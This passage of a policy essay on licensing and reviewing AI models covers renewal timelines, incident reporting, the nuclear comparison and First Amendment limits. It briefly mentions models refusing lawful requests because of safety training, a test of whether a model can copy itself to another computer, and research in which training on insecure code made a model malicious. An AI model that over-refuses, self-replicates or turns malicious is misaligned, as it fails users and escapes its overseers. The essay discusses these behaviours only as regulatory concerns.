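The later-grounds rule allows another 60 days to file when new grounds arise. A challenger who filed on day 200 would leave 100 days for a ruling before the model's replacement, and one who waited until the last day would leave 40. Even the earlier filing could be too late. If the agency took 120 days to propose a decision, as the NRC's guidance allowed in 2017, it would do so on day 320, after the developer had replaced the model. The developer would also argue that the grounds arose with the first injury, in which case the deadline would have passed on day 180. The statute should therefore treat evidence of a pattern as a new ground even if people already knew of a single case.

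With a renewable approval, the developer has to justify keeping the model on sale, and no victim needs to start a case. But renewals can come too late. On day 180 the agency knows of one injury at most and will probably renew, and the next renewal falls 60 days after the replacement. If evidence is equally likely to appear at any time between renewals, the average delay before the agency considers it is 90 days. Renewing every 30 days would cut that to 15 days, but an agency supervising 20 models would then have about 240 renewals a year instead of about 40.

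Existing examples use longer intervals. The EU gives some medicines a one-year conditional approval so that patients can have them while the company completes its studies. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to hold a public charter and renew it every 10 years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). On average, five years would pass between new evidence appearing and the next renewal. But the charter would cover the whole company, and Jayapal's plan would separately require federal approval before high-risk systems are released. She has not yet introduced the plan as a bill.

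Incident reports would change the three designs in different ways. Suppose the model also injures people on days 140 and 160, and the developer learns of each injury immediately and must report it within 15 days. The agency would have three reports by day 175. Under the fixed deadline, outsiders still could not bring a challenge, so any review would depend on the agency acting on its own initiative.

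Under the later-grounds rule, publishing the three reports could start the 60-day period on day 175. The ruling would come sooner, but a patient who first heard of the pattern on day 200 would have only 35 days left. If the agency kept the reports secret, as California does, the period could end before any challenger knew it had started, so it should run from publication.

The reports would matter most for the renewable approval, because they would arrive just before the agency had to decide. Five days is too short for a proper investigation, so the agency would need the power to renew the approval for a month, perhaps on condition that the developer block the dangerous answers in the meantime.

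A drafter could combine the designs by requiring a review between renewals after several serious reports. In this example, the review could start on day 175, leaving 125 days before the replacement. The law would have to account for the number of users, since three injuries among 10,000 users are more alarming than three among 100 million. It should also accept reports from hospitals and patients, because a developer that had to report only the injuries it knew about would have an incentive not to look for others.

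### Approval before release or review afterwards

Supporters of approval before release argue that some mistakes cannot be corrected. The United States vets medicines, cars and reactors before the public is exposed to them, and Sexton sees no reason to treat the most powerful AI models differently. Mark and Scher add that governments have usually tightened rules only after a disaster, and that there may be no second chance with a system more intelligent than people.

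The best argument against approval is that it gives less protection than it appears to. The Federal Aviation Administration, whose methods Salvador wants to adapt, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Sexton himself writes that deeming a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and wants oversight to continue after release. Approval also takes years at some agencies, while developers release new models every few months.

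The 737 MAX also shows how approving a product can help an agency review it later. The aviation agency grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had corrected the design. It could do so because the aircraft could not fly without the agency's certificate, and because the agency already had the documents on which it had based that certificate. An agency that first hears of an AI model after an accident has neither advantage.

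Supporters of intervening after release can argue that use reveals dangers that tests miss, and that the government can then act on evidence instead of predictions. Most of the bills before Congress take this approach, as does Anthropic's draft. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories have not caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose licensing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), partly because it would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a flaw in one company's model could affect everybody.

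The objection to reviewing releases only after harm is that somebody has to be hurt first. The absence of worse harm so far is also weak evidence about future models. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, says that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). President Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing" by the industry, which would give outsiders no approval to contest and no right to a review.

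The choice between prior approval and later review should depend mainly on whether the developer can undo the release. A quick review afterwards may be enough for a hosted model whose likely harms are limited. The case for prior approval is much stronger for an open-weight model, or for any model that might help someone kill thousands of people. Senate negotiators seem to want both approaches. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would let the government block unsafe models and would also impose a duty of care on developers.

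### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) defends the comparison with nuclear energy on practical grounds. Training a frontier model takes huge, expensive and visible data centres, and regulators could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the sensitive goods covered by international nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers. On this measure, AI should be easier to supervise than nuclear technology.

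The comparison with nuclear power is weaker once people start using the model. The United States has about 95 power reactors, each in one place, while a hosted model can reach hundreds of millions of people. Nuclear projects often take 10 to 20 years, according to Guerra and Khlaaf, while OpenAI made additions to Astra's system card a week apart. AI also lacks an agreed list of accidents to analyse.

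Nuclear regulators did not start with a complete list of possible accidents either. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 pioneered calculating how likely severe reactor accidents were. Guerra and Khlaaf recount that it overlooked several causes, including earthquakes and ageing equipment, and that the NRC moved away from it in 1979. Regulators still kept and improved its basic method. An AI agency could begin with a short list of known accidents and add to it after every serious incident. It would probably learn more slowly than nuclear regulators did, because two reactors of the same design tend to fail in similar ways, while a new model may behave quite differently from the one before it.

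Nuclear law is therefore a better guide to supervising developers than to giving a hearing to the people a model affects. Belfield acknowledges a limit even for supervision, since regulators could no longer rely on watching a few large data centres if better algorithms let small companies train dangerous models cheaply or spread the training over many sites.

### The free-speech objection to licensing

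A prior restraint is a government ban on speech that has not yet been published, and American courts presume that such bans violate the First Amendment. If a model is a form of speech, a developer that needs permission to release it is in the same position as a newspaper that needs permission to print.

In the 1990s, the government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence to publish his encryption program abroad. He argued that this rule was an unlawful prior restraint on his source code, and a district court and then an appeals court agreed. But the appeals court withdrew its judgment to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the Supreme Court never considered the question.

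Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss. They doubt that it protects a model's parameters, which are machine instructions that no human can read as an argument. If they are right, a government could more easily stop the publication of an open-weight model, but no court has settled the point. They also expect courts to treat text that people produce with a model as the users' own speech, so a licensing system could still restrict protected speech.

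Mark and Scher mainly reply that the Constitution allows some licensing of speech if the procedure is fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision, access to a court and a burden of proof on the censor. Mark and Scher add clear standards for granting or refusing a licence, which the Court has required in other cases. A law on AI releases could include all four safeguards. The export-control letter that suspended Anthropic's models in June included almost none of them.

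Courts are also more tolerant of a safety test that does not depend on what anyone says, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer. A rule against explaining how to make a biological weapon does depend on what is said, so the government would have to show that the rule served a compelling interest and restricted little else. It might succeed, since in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court let the government ban even training terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully, without proof that an attack on the United States was imminent.

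Opponents still have a good argument that training a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it talks about other subjects. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure computer code made it malicious in unrelated conversations, and evidence that safety training can worsen some political biases. They expect a better understanding of models to reduce such effects, but have not shown that it will. In the meantime, an agency could require developers to check whether a new safeguard also makes the model refuse lawful requests.

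The same concern applies when an agency is late in deciding on a renewal. If the approval lapsed, users would lose a lawful service even though nobody had found anything wrong with it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, many federal licences already stay in force until the agency decides, provided the holder applied for renewal on time. An AI law could keep that rule and let the agency suspend the model separately if it had evidence of danger.

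The First Amendment still applies when the government reviews a model only after its release, because an order to withdraw the model also restricts what people can say and read. But by then the government would have evidence of a particular harm, and could often restrict only the function that caused it.
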